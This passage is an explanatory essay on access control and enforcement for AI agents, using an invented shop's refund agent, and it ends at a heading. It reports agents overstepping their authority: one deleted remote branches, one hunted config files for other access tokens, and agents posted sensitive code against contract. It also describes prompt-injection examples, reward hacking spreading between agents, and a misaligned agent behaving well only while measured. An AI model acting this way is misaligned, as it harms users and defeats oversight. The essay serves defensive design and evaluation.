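# Fixed permissions and variable behaviour: access control for AI agents that sometimes err

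## Why do yes-or-no permissions fit AI agents badly?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. When a person or program asks to open a file, change a record or move money, software checks the request against written rules and returns yes or no. Companies now give the same kind of permission to AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the next step. An agent may use the same permission well in the morning and badly in the afternoon.

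### From request to decision

A support clerk at an online shop clicks a button to refund a customer $60. The request has a subject (the clerk), an action (pay a refund) and a resource (the order). The shop's software decides whether to allow each request by applying a policy, a set of written rules, which might let support staff refund any order up to $400 within 30 days of delivery. One component, the policy decision point, works out the answer. Another, the policy enforcement point, intercepts the request and either passes it to the payment system or stops it. CyberDefenders' *Attribute-Based Access Control (ABAC)*, a glossary entry for security analysts, uses these names for the two components.

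A grant is permission to perform a kind of action on a kind of resource. Role-based access control ties grants to jobs, so someone with the role "support" may pay refunds but someone with the role "warehouse" may not. Attribute-based access control decides each request using facts about it. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists these facts as attributes of the subject, the object and the operation, and in some cases conditions in the environment. The shop's $400 ceiling and 30-day window are attribute-based rules.

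Least privilege is the principle that each holder should have only the grants its work requires. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock applies it to agents by tying each grant to one task. For example, the system might let an agent read three specific tables for the next ten minutes and deny it everything else. For human staff, Silverlock notes, least privilege is often a policy that someone reviews every quarter, but agents that exist for a few minutes need it applied in real time. Smaller grants limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't determine how well it uses the access it still has.

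### Agents and tool calls

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To make an agent, a developer runs the model in a loop inside a program called a harness, which supplies an instruction and a list of available tools. The model's output can then include a tool call, which is a request to an outside program with the details filled in, such as a $60 refund for order 1182. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer. One complete run on a task is called an episode.

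The harness is a natural place for an enforcement point because tool calls pass through it. Silverlock puts one there and another in the network, but none in the prompt. An instruction such as "never send data to third parties" influences the model's behaviour, but other text can lead the model to ignore it.

Suppose the shop replaces its clerk with a refund agent under the same policy. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the delivery record and the return rules, pays the refund and writes an email. The policy's wording stays the same, and so does its old assumption about whoever holds the permission. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) observe that security engineers historically treated authorization as a proxy for trust, assuming that whoever passed the check would behave predictably afterwards. Their counterexample is an agent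 with permission to read email, which it can use to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on the text the model is given. Shi and colleagues also argue that static permissions cannot govern agents at all, but this example does not depend on that much stronger claim.

Shops have managed with yes-or-no permissions for human clerks, even though clerks also misread rules, have bad days and get talked into refunds by fraudsters. Silverlock argues that agents differ mainly in their speed, because rate limits and anomaly alarms that suit human activity may react too late to an agent. Agents may also repeat a mistake more widely. When a clerk misunderstands the return rules, the mistakes are limited to that clerk's work, but a shop that runs one model behind every episode may get the same misreading in all of them.

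### Same grant, different conduct

Some of the variation is random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At 1.0 it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how this randomness affects tool calls by running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks at temperature 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs began with the model.

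Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs, using two scores. The first measures how closely the two runs' lists of tools matched. It divides the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other by the length of the longer list, then subtracts the result from 1. This score averaged 0.87. The second is the share of arguments (the details inside each call) that the two runs had in common at the same step, and it averaged 0.69. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but differed more in the arguments they used.

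Much of that variation looked harmless. When the tool sequences matched closely, agents got the task right 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% otherwise, while agreement on arguments had no significant relation to success. This is little reassurance for a shop, because the tools covered things like contacts, calendars and email, where "Alice" and "alice" find the same person. In a refund, one of the arguments is the amount, so a different argument can mean the wrong payment. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones, so the exact scores will have changed.

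Vague instructions widened the spread more than switching models did. Agreement on arguments fell to 0.52 on requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", against 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. The consequences can be more serious than a scheduling error. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by the AI company Anthropic, describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (disused lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

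Context also changes, both between episodes and within one. Every tool result becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next step, so a stale delivery record at step 3 alters step 4. Some of that text may come from an attacker who has planted instructions in material the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Silverlock gives the example of an accounting agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. One ledger memo contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case with the processor. The original task grant allowed the agent to open support cases. Silverlock's design stops the leak only because it withdraws that permission before any protected data reaches the model.

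### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, does not eliminate the variation on ordinary hosted services. Anthropic warns developers in its documentation that identical inputs may still produce different outputs.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers round the numbers they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the order of the additions changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model picks. The company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000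 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The company then rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, a workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the new routines. Providers could therefore remove variation at temperature zero by accepting slower processing, but they mostly don't.

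Small differences in wording can change what an agent does later, because it builds on its own earlier output. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 software repairs. Runs of the same task usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of tokens, and then developed into different strategies. Even at temperature zero, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run through the set and 25.2% in its best. Another agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at that setting.

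How much results vary between runs depends heavily on the task. Passonneau, Radcliffe and colleagues, in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, saw the accuracy of hosted models differ by up to 15% between runs on supposedly deterministic settings. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, reports a much smaller spread, with repeated runs at temperature zero getting 1,199, 1,200 and 1,210 of 1,540 questions right.

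Some current models do not allow this remedy. *Claude Platform* (2026), Anthropic's release notes, records in May that Claude Opus 4.8, like 4.7, returns an error if a developer sets a non-default temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting.

Even if a provider delivered perfect repeatability, so that the same text always led to the same tool call, customers would still write different messages. An agent that misread one kind of message would misread it every time.

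### Rule, conduct and scope

It helps to keep three questions apart here:

- Is the decision rule deterministic? It is if the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. The shop's refund rule passes, whoever sends the request.
- Is the agent's conduct predictable? It is if someone can tell in advance which requests the agent will send.
- Was the action within the authorization scope? The scope is what the person who gave the task has allowed, and it may be narrower than what the agent is technically able to do.

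Suppose the shop's manager tells the agent to refund the items that customers send back. A customer buys a kettle and a lamp for $90 and returns only the lamp, but the agent refunds the full $90. The decision rule allows the refund because the order is recent and the sum is under $400, even though the manager authorised a refund only for the lamp. If the agent does this with every partial return, its behaviour is predictable but still wrong. An agent's behaviour can also vary while staying within its authority. In Yagubyan's runs, fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word, even where the tool calls were the same, but a differently worded email seldom exceeds anyone's authority.

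The shop could add a rule that caps each refund at the value of the returned items, but somebody has to foresee the case first. People also tend to state the scope of a task in ordinary language, which a rule on amounts and dates does not capture. Anthropic handles this in its coding agent with a permission checker, a separate model that decides whether a proposed action may run. The checker is instructed to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This addresses scope directly, but it replaces the fixed rule with a language model, which may give different answers to the same request.

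### Four causes of dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons why its coding agent might do something dangerous. The first is overeagerness, where the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident, the agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The refund agent would be overeager if it added a $50 goodwill payment that nobody had offered.

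The second cause is honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. The shop's agent might refund the wrong one of two customers named J. Smith. The third cause is prompt injection, which for the shop could be a customer's message containing a line written to look like an order from the manager. The last is misalignment, where the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote, at the time of its 4.6 models, that it did not see this in practice but tested every release for it.

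Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action, but the causes matter to anyone trying to measure reliability. A company can measure how often mistakes and overeagerness occur in ordinary traffic. Attackers choose their moment and repeat whatever works, so a rate measured in quiet months is a poor guide to a month with an attacker. A misaligned agent might behave well while it is being measured.

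### The refund agent in numbers

The shop's policy approves any payout whose order, amount and date pass its checks, whether the chance that the payout is wrong is one in ten thousand or one in three. Four invented figures illustrate what this leaves out.

| The refund agent (invented numbers) | |
|---|---|
| Tool calls per refund request | 20 |
| Chance of error per tool call | 0.5% |
| Loss per wrong payout | $400 |
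| Cost of one human review | $2 |

The 0.5% error rate is the share of actions that are wrong or outside the authorization scope. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 calls are correct is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%. Nearly one request in ten therefore contains an error, though many of these errors will be harmless, such as a needless second lookup.

The expected loss from errors depends on which steps can cause a wrong payout. If only an error in the payout call itself loses money, the expected loss is 0.5% of $400, or $2 per request. A review also costs $2, so checking every payout would at best break even, and only if the reviewer caught every error. If an error at any step can cause a wrong payout, the expected loss is about $38 per request, and a review saves more than it costs even if the reviewer catches only one wrong payout in ten.

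Errors at different steps are probably not independent. An agent that misreads the return rules at step 4 will tend to get steps 5 to 20 wrong too. For the same average error rate, this clustering means that fewer requests have errors, but each affected request has several.

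## How much can fixed rules guarantee on their own?

Shi and colleagues claim that static permissions cannot govern agents at all, but their proof addresses whether anyone can predict an agent's behaviour before it runs. Enforcement is easier, because an enforcement point only has to block a forbidden call when it arrives.

### The argument from the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can examine every other program and always say correctly whether it will eventually stop. This question is called the halting problem, and computer scientists describe questions of this kind as undecidable. Shi and colleagues argue that an agent with external memory and tools can carry out any computation, so questions about its future conduct run into the same limit. Their theorem asks whether a given agent will ever, on any input, take an action that its permissions forbid. The proof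 has four steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect verifier exists, which reads any agent and correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe".
2. Pick any program M and any input w. Write an agent with instructions to ignore all outside requests, simulate M on w, and delete the system's root directory if and only if M stops.
3. Submit this agent to the verifier. "Unsafe" means that M stops on w, and "safe" means that it runs forever.
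4. The verifier has now solved the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect verifier exists.

Shi and colleagues extend the argument to permissions that take context into account. An agent might list the files in a directory, which looks harmless, and then delete them all. Checking only the first step misses the danger, while looking ahead requires predicting the whole run. They conclude that permissions should depend on a running estimate of trust against risk. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) uses the same mathematics to show, in a case close to the shop's, that no analysis can decide for arbitrary programs whether an agent "stays within its refund limit".

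The shop can still enforce the limit despite these results. It doesn't need to know whether the agent in step 2 will ever try to delete the root directory, because a rule against deletions blocks the call whenever the agent makes it. Likewise, a counter on the payment tool keeps every agent within its refund limit, including agents that nobody could analyse. In the second argument, listing the files did no harm, and the deletion is a separate call that the enforcement point can block.

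*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that no finite set of checkable rules can clear every safe program in advance, although anyone watching a program will eventually see any forbidden action it performs. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. Clearing that program would require a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that this difficulty comes from programs built to cause it and is not typical. A time limit on programs makes their safety decidable, but a checker that is always right must then run for nearly the whole limit on some of them. A refund episode of 20 calls is bounded in this way, though nobody could run it in advance on every possible customer message.

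The theorem therefore rules out certifying arbitrary agents in advance. Shi and colleagues' email example raises a different problem, because the rules permit the harmful action. How much a better rule could help depends on what a run-time rule can express.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a mechanism that only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation can enforce only safety properties. These are policies where every violation becomes definite after a finite number of steps. That is, if an execution σ violates the policy, there is a number i such that every execution that begins with the first i steps of σ also violates it.

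Access control qualifies, because the violation happens at the forbidden call. A rule can also depend on what the program did earlier. Schneider's example forbids sending messages after reading a file, and a monitor can enforce this by recording whether the program has read a file. The shop could likewise forbid a payout on any order whose return record the agent has edited during the episode.

A monitor cannot guarantee that something good will eventually happen. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's theory to tool-using agents and gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The monitor cannot take back a payment that has gone out. If it blocks payments, it also blocks those that would have been confirmed.

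A monitor cannot control information exactly, for a different reason. Whether an email leaks a customer's secret depends partly on what the email would have said if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only the run that happened. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no outside email after the agent has read a customer record, but that rule also blocks harmless emails. Schneider notes the extreme case, a policy that permits no execution at all.

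The theory also assumes that the monitor can stop the program, that every relevant step passes through the monitor, and that the program cannot tamper with it. A rule about sending messages works only if its designers have found every way to send one, and Schneider warns that some of these ways may lie deep in the system. Silverlock therefore has a second enforcement point in the network, because an agent that can open its own internet connection can bypass the harness. A sandbox, a closed environment where code can reach only listed files and addresses, also helps prevent this.

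### Caps, limits and lists

Under these assumptions, the shop can guarantee a limit on its refund losses. Suppose the enforcement point refuses any refund above $400 and any refund after the fiftieth in a day. The agent then cannot pay out more than 50 × $400 = $20,000 a day. This limit holds even if the agent errs on every request or an attacker controls it completely, so the shop doesn't need to estimate an error rate.

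The ceiling is far above the shop's expected loss. With the invented figures used earlier, 50 refunds a day bring an expected daily loss of $100 if only errors in the payout call matter, and about $1,900 if an error at any step can cause a wrong payout. Lowering the daily limit to $5,000 would cut the worst case by three-quarters. If the average refund is $60, a normal day's total is $3,000, so the limit would rarely be reached, but it would hold up valid refunds on a day when many customers return expensive items.

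Caps also depend on careful counting. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for authorizing tool calls in which an approved attempt counts against the quota even if its outcome is unknown. If a payment request times out and the agent tries again, both payments may go through, so a shop that counted only confirmed refunds could exceed its limit. The count must also cover all copies of the agent together, or two copies could each pay out the fiftieth refund.

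An allowlist permits only the tools, recipients or files it names. Its precision depends on the agent's tools. *Tether* (2026) compares rules for an agent that handles files. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying, a rule can forbid uploading a file copied from a confidential list unless the agent has since rewritten it. If the agent has only a general command line, each action is a string of text, and the rule can only approximate that restriction. Similarly, the shop can write more precise rules for a refund tool with separate fields for order, amount and destination than for a general payment console.

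### Following the data

None of these rules depends on where a value came from. A cap allows the same payment whether the bank account number came from the shop's own records or from a fraudster's email. Information-flow rules attach a label to each value, keep the label attached as the agent uses the value, and check the label before a sensitive call.

The best-known system of this kind for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025. It splits the work between two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. A planning model sees the user's instruction and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks the source of every value and checks the policy at each tool call.

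At the shop, the program might fetch a customer's message, have the quarantined model extract the order number, look up the order and pay the refund if the goods have been returned. A message containing "also send $400 to this account" cannot add a step, because the planning model never receives it. The message can still supply a false order number. CaMeL therefore also allows rules on the values, such as a rule that the payout destination must come from the shop's records.

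Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with attacks planted in tool results, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks against 84% for an undefended agent, according to figures cited in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, with an adapted version, none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The setup may explain part of the difference. CaMeL's planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs a description of the output format, which AgentDojo does not supply by default.

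Peters-Gill and colleagues added such descriptions and tested five models on a different set of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The restrictions seem to reduce stronger models' performance less, though still considerably.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee can fail when one protected agent instructs another. In their example, a coordinating agent included a summary of database records in its request to a notification agent. The records contained a planted instruction, which the second agent treated as part of its user's request, and it emailed private data to the attacker. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% when agents also had to pass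 untrusted values separately from instructions. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test even without CaMeL. The researchers don't conclude that it is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods broke through every frontier model in a large trial elsewhere.

Stricter rules can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) checks an agent's complete plan before it runs and rejects any plan in which untrusted data drives a sensitive action. On AgentDojo, these rules reduced successful attacks to zero under the attack tested, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because legitimate work often depends on outside data. For example, a refund usually starts with an order number from the customer, which such a rule could refuse to use. Designers can relax the rules, but Garby (2026) argues in *The LLMbda Calculus* that reviewers must then scrutinise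 the relaxation itself.

How useful an agent remains under fixed rules depends heavily on what the system does after a refusal. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested data-flow rules on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark where agents must act on information from outside documents. When the system ended the episode at the first violation, task completion fell 36.2 percentage points below the undefended level. When it returned a general warning and let the agent continue, the drop was 10.5 points. When it explained the broken rule and pointed to acceptable data, completion rose 6.5 points above the undefended level, to 61%, and no attacks succeeded. Fixed rules therefore don't have to make an agent less useful. However, some of the rules relied on a language model to judge whether a text contained instructions aimed at the agent, so the result can't be credited to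 fixed logic alone.

### ActGov

Someone still has to write the rules, and an agent with dozens of tools needs many. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to draft the rules but keeps it out of the final decision.

The first step is to define a fixed list of facts, called records, that a rule may mention. Some records come directly from system data, such as which tool the agent wants to call. Others require someone to read text, such as whether a payment destination came from the user or from an email. Each record can take only a few predefined values.

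A language model then drafts rules from the tools' specifications, examples of normal tasks, and attacks that got through earlier versions. The rules set out which tools each task may use, what no task may ever do, and what must happen before a doubtful action can proceed.

Next, a solver called Z3 searches for any combination of record values for which the draft rules would break a stated security requirement. Suppose the shop requires that no money go to an account named in a customer's message, but the draft rule mentions only refunds. Z3 would return a counterexample in which the agent sends a goodwill payment to such an account. The model revises the draft, and the cycle repeats until Z3 finds no counterexample. This proves that the rules meet the stated requirements for every combination of record values, but the proof doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote down.

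After an administrator reviews the result, the rules are frozen. At run time, ActGov intercepts each tool call, fills in the records and applies the rules. The same records always produce the same decision. A model still fills in the records that depend on reading text, but it does not decide whether the call may proceed.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn with four models. The completion rates below come from runs without an attack.

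| Model running the agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ActGov | Attacks successful, no defence | Attacks successful, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |

No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and task completion fell by 4 to 14 points. In the same study, adapted versions of CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, but CaMeL is difficult to adapt, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

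The good results depend on how the rules are prepared. For the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds with human review. With five automatic rounds, less data and no reviewer, the DeepSeek agent's completion rate fell to between 28.3% and 53.3%, depending on which model drafted the rules. Several things changed at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to the missing reviewer alone. Rules developed on AgentDojo let the same agent complete only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks, though they blocked every attack. Similarly, if a shop added a new product line or payment method, its agent might refuse ordinary work until someone updated the rules.

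### The case for keeping probability out of the decision

ActGov's design reflects a common view among security engineers that the last step before an action should be a fixed rule. One reason is that fixed rules are easier to audit. If a customer complains about a refused refund, the shop can point to the rule and the facts that triggered it. It can also test a new rule against last year's orders before using it. Silverlock's goal is for the policy that an auditor reads to be the policy that runs, which is hard if the decision depends on how a model interprets each case.

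Fixed rules help prevent fraud because they give repeatable answers. A customer who sends the same refund request ten times, with the same facts behind it, gets the same answer each time, whereas a model that decides case by case might refuse nine times and approve the tenth.

A second model will also approve some bad actions and block some good ones, and the text that misled the agent may mislead it too. Fixed rules are easier to combine. Schneider showed that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies at once, so the shop can add a daily cap and the $400 limit will still hold.

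These are good reasons to use fixed rules wherever the shop can state what it wants in terms of facts it can check, but a badly written rule makes the same mistake every time. Translating rules from ordinary language is a weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. The review rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak, so the exact figures may not hold up. Even a solver that works correctly can approve a mistranslated rule.

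### What fixed rules leave open

Most refund mistakes would pass the shop's rules, as the refund for the unreturned kettle did. A rule requiring the item to be returned would catch that mistake, but not a refund to a customer who had already received a replacement. Silverlock acknowledges that tight limits on an agent's capabilities do not prove that every permitted output is safe.

Harm can also build up from steps that are each acceptable. Rules that refer to earlier steps can catch some of these sequences, but *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such rules may depend on text that an attacker can write. If the shop pays refunds only after a warehouse email confirms the return, a fraudster can try to forge the email. Even when a system blocks single unsafe actions, the agent may still not complete its task safely. In one study that Dantas and colleagues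 describe, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

Other rules require judgement to apply. Ray contrasts a daily cap on transfers, which software can check exactly, with a rule against emailing personal information to outsiders. Applying the second rule means deciding whether a text contains personal information, and that decision will sometimes be wrong. ActGov has the same weakness when a model determines where a payment destination came from.

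Suppose the shop refunds damaged goods only if the customer's photo shows the damage. The rule is fixed, but a model has to check the photo for damage. If the model reports damage in 2% of photos of undamaged goods, the software will approve those claims even though it applies the rule perfectly. The shop can measure this error rate only by checking the model's results against cases where the correct answer is known.

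## How often do agents exceed their authority, and how is that measured?

Suppose a senior clerk at the shop reviews 1,000 of last month's refund requests and marks everything the agent did wrong. At 20 tool calls per request, the clerk checks 20,000 calls and finds 100 errors, spread over 60 requests. The per-action error rate is 0.5%. The per-episode rate, the share of complete runs with at least one error, is 6%. Both figures describe the same agent in the same month, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per action or per episode.

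Splitting the errors by class of action also helps. If 80 of the 100 errors were needless lookups and 20 were wrong payouts, then 2% of the 1,000 payouts were wrong, four times the overall rate. The clerk must also choose whether to count the actions the agent proposed or only those that ran. If the $400 limit stopped a $900 payout, the shop lost nothing, but the agent still made a mistake, so proposed actions are the better measure of the agent. Executed actions are the better measure of the whole system, which includes the limit.

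### From one call to a whole episode

If each of n calls independently has probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 0.5% per call, that chance is about 9.5% for 20 calls and 63% for 200. An agent that is good enough for refunds could therefore be a poor choice for a stocktake that takes ten times as many calls.

Unless errors are independent, the average error rate per call, p, only sets limits on the chance of at least one error in n calls. That chance can be as low as p, if errors always occur together, and as high as n × p (capped at 100%), if they never do. With p at 0.5%, the range is 0.5% to 10% for 20 calls and 0.5% to 100% for 200 calls. The table compares independent errors with a case that has the same 0.5% average, but where the agent errs on 5% of calls in one-tenth of its tasks and never in the rest.

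| Calls per episode | Episodes with an error, independent errors | Episodes with an error, errors confined to a tenth of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |

Both columns have the same total number of errors. In the clustered case, a bad episode of 200 calls contains ten errors on average, which may be easier to notice but harder to clean up. The rate of harm per episode can also be high even when the error rate per step is low, for reasons that belong in a discussion of statistical guarantees.

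Errors can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on whether agents that could see one another's work would cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the shop's refund agents read each other's case notes, one bad shortcut could affect a whole day's refunds.

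### Running the same task again

A single run cannot show whether an agent fails a task every time or one time in ten. Researchers therefore repeat each task k times and report pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability ρ on each independent run, pass^k is ρ^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k.

Even one breach of authority in k runs is a problem, so evaluators need to estimate the chance of at least one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased way to do this from N recorded runs. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one breach. If an agent exceeds its authority in one of ten runs, 30% of the possible groups of three contain that run, so the estimated chance of a breach in three new attempts is 30%.

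Raising an agent's average success rate to the power k can give a poor estimate of its chance of succeeding in all k runs of a task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that this calculation often fails because runs are not independent. It also fails when tasks differ in difficulty. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), each agent attempted 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of runs. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, it would succeed in all 20 runs of a task about 0.002% of the time. The measured estimate was 46.89%, because Astra tended to succeed at a task nearly always or hardly ever. Kimi-K3 was far less consistent. It succeeded at least once on 93.89% of tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 runs was only 17.60%.

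If an agent's failures are concentrated in recognizable kinds of task, a company can withhold those tasks with a fixed rule and let the agent do the rest. But if the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at most tasks, no rule about task types will separate the good runs from the bad ones. GPT-5.2 was closer to the second pattern. It completed 44 tasks in all 20 runs, 77 in none and 386 in only some.

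Consistency also differs by type of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts its analytical tasks by whether the right decision is to go ahead, stop or divert, and gives agents three attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on tasks where it should stop than on those where it should go ahead, and GLM-5.3-Flash was the reverse. On tasks where the right decision was to divert, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts. An overall average would hide these differences from an organisation that mainly needs to know whether an agent stops when it should.

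An agent can reach the same result on every run while taking different actions each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency of outcomes and consistency of actions separately, because varying action sequences make compliance audits harder. Much published work measures neither. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too often report a success rate from a single run and rarely state how many runs they used.

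### AuthorizationBench

These studies mostly measure whether an agent completes its task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on authority. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, is built from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority.

Each task has an authorization contract with three parts: the user's instruction, a list of outcomes that count as completing the task, and a list of forbidden actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but posting to the forum from the user's account is forbidden. One agent posted sensitive code there and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task and exceeded its authority in the same run. For the refund agent, the instruction might be to refund what customers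 send back. Refunding the lamp would then count as completing the task, and refunding the kettle would be forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Most of the pressures are ordinary, such as a vague instruction, a permitted route that takes more steps than a shortcut, or someone without authority saying that an extra step is fine. The agents worked in a simulated environment that did not block forbidden actions, so the results show how the agents behave without an enforcement point. Every task could be completed within scope.

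The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a human checker agreed with its verdicts on scope in 97 of 100 cases. Agents exceeded their scope in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. The rate among completed runs was 19.1%, almost the same as the overall rate, so finishing the job did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its scope.

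| Share of runs out of scope | Low effort | High effort | Benign pressure | Malicious injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All | 19.3% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 17.6% |

More reasoning made almost no difference on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more. Both differences were statistically significant. Raising the effort setting as a safety measure might therefore make some models overstep more.

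The last two columns come from 87 pairs of tasks, each with one version that applies benign pressure and one that contains a planted malicious text. Benign pressure led to more breaches than malicious text in all four models, possibly because developers train models to resist injected commands, while a vague instruction contains nothing suspicious for the model to notice. The malicious texts were fixed in advance, so the 17.6% figure is little evidence of how often a fraudster who adapts would succeed.

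The potential for harm made little difference. In 91 other pairs, agents exceeded their scope in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm, such as a financial loss, and in 20.8% when it would not. This gap could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues treated each pair as one observation, they found that a gap this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. That figure would be about 0.2% if all 2,184 matched runs were independent, but the 24 runs of a single scenario are not, so they were right to rely on the test by pair.

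#### Repeated runs

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report running 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, giving 720 combinations of agent and task. A single run completed the task and stayed within scope 75.7% of the time. All three runs did so in 63.6% of combinations, compared with the roughly 43% expected if runs were independent. At least one of the three runs exceeded its scope in 24.3% of combinations.

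If breaches were independent across runs at the full benchmark's rate of 19.2%, about 47% of agent-task combinations would have had at least one breach in three runs. If each agent either always or never overstepped on a given task, the figure would have been about 19%. The observed figure is much closer to 19%, so most breaches seem to recur when the same agent repeats the same task. This makes them easier to find by testing, though three runs will usually miss a breach that happens one time in fifty.

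#### Asking the user

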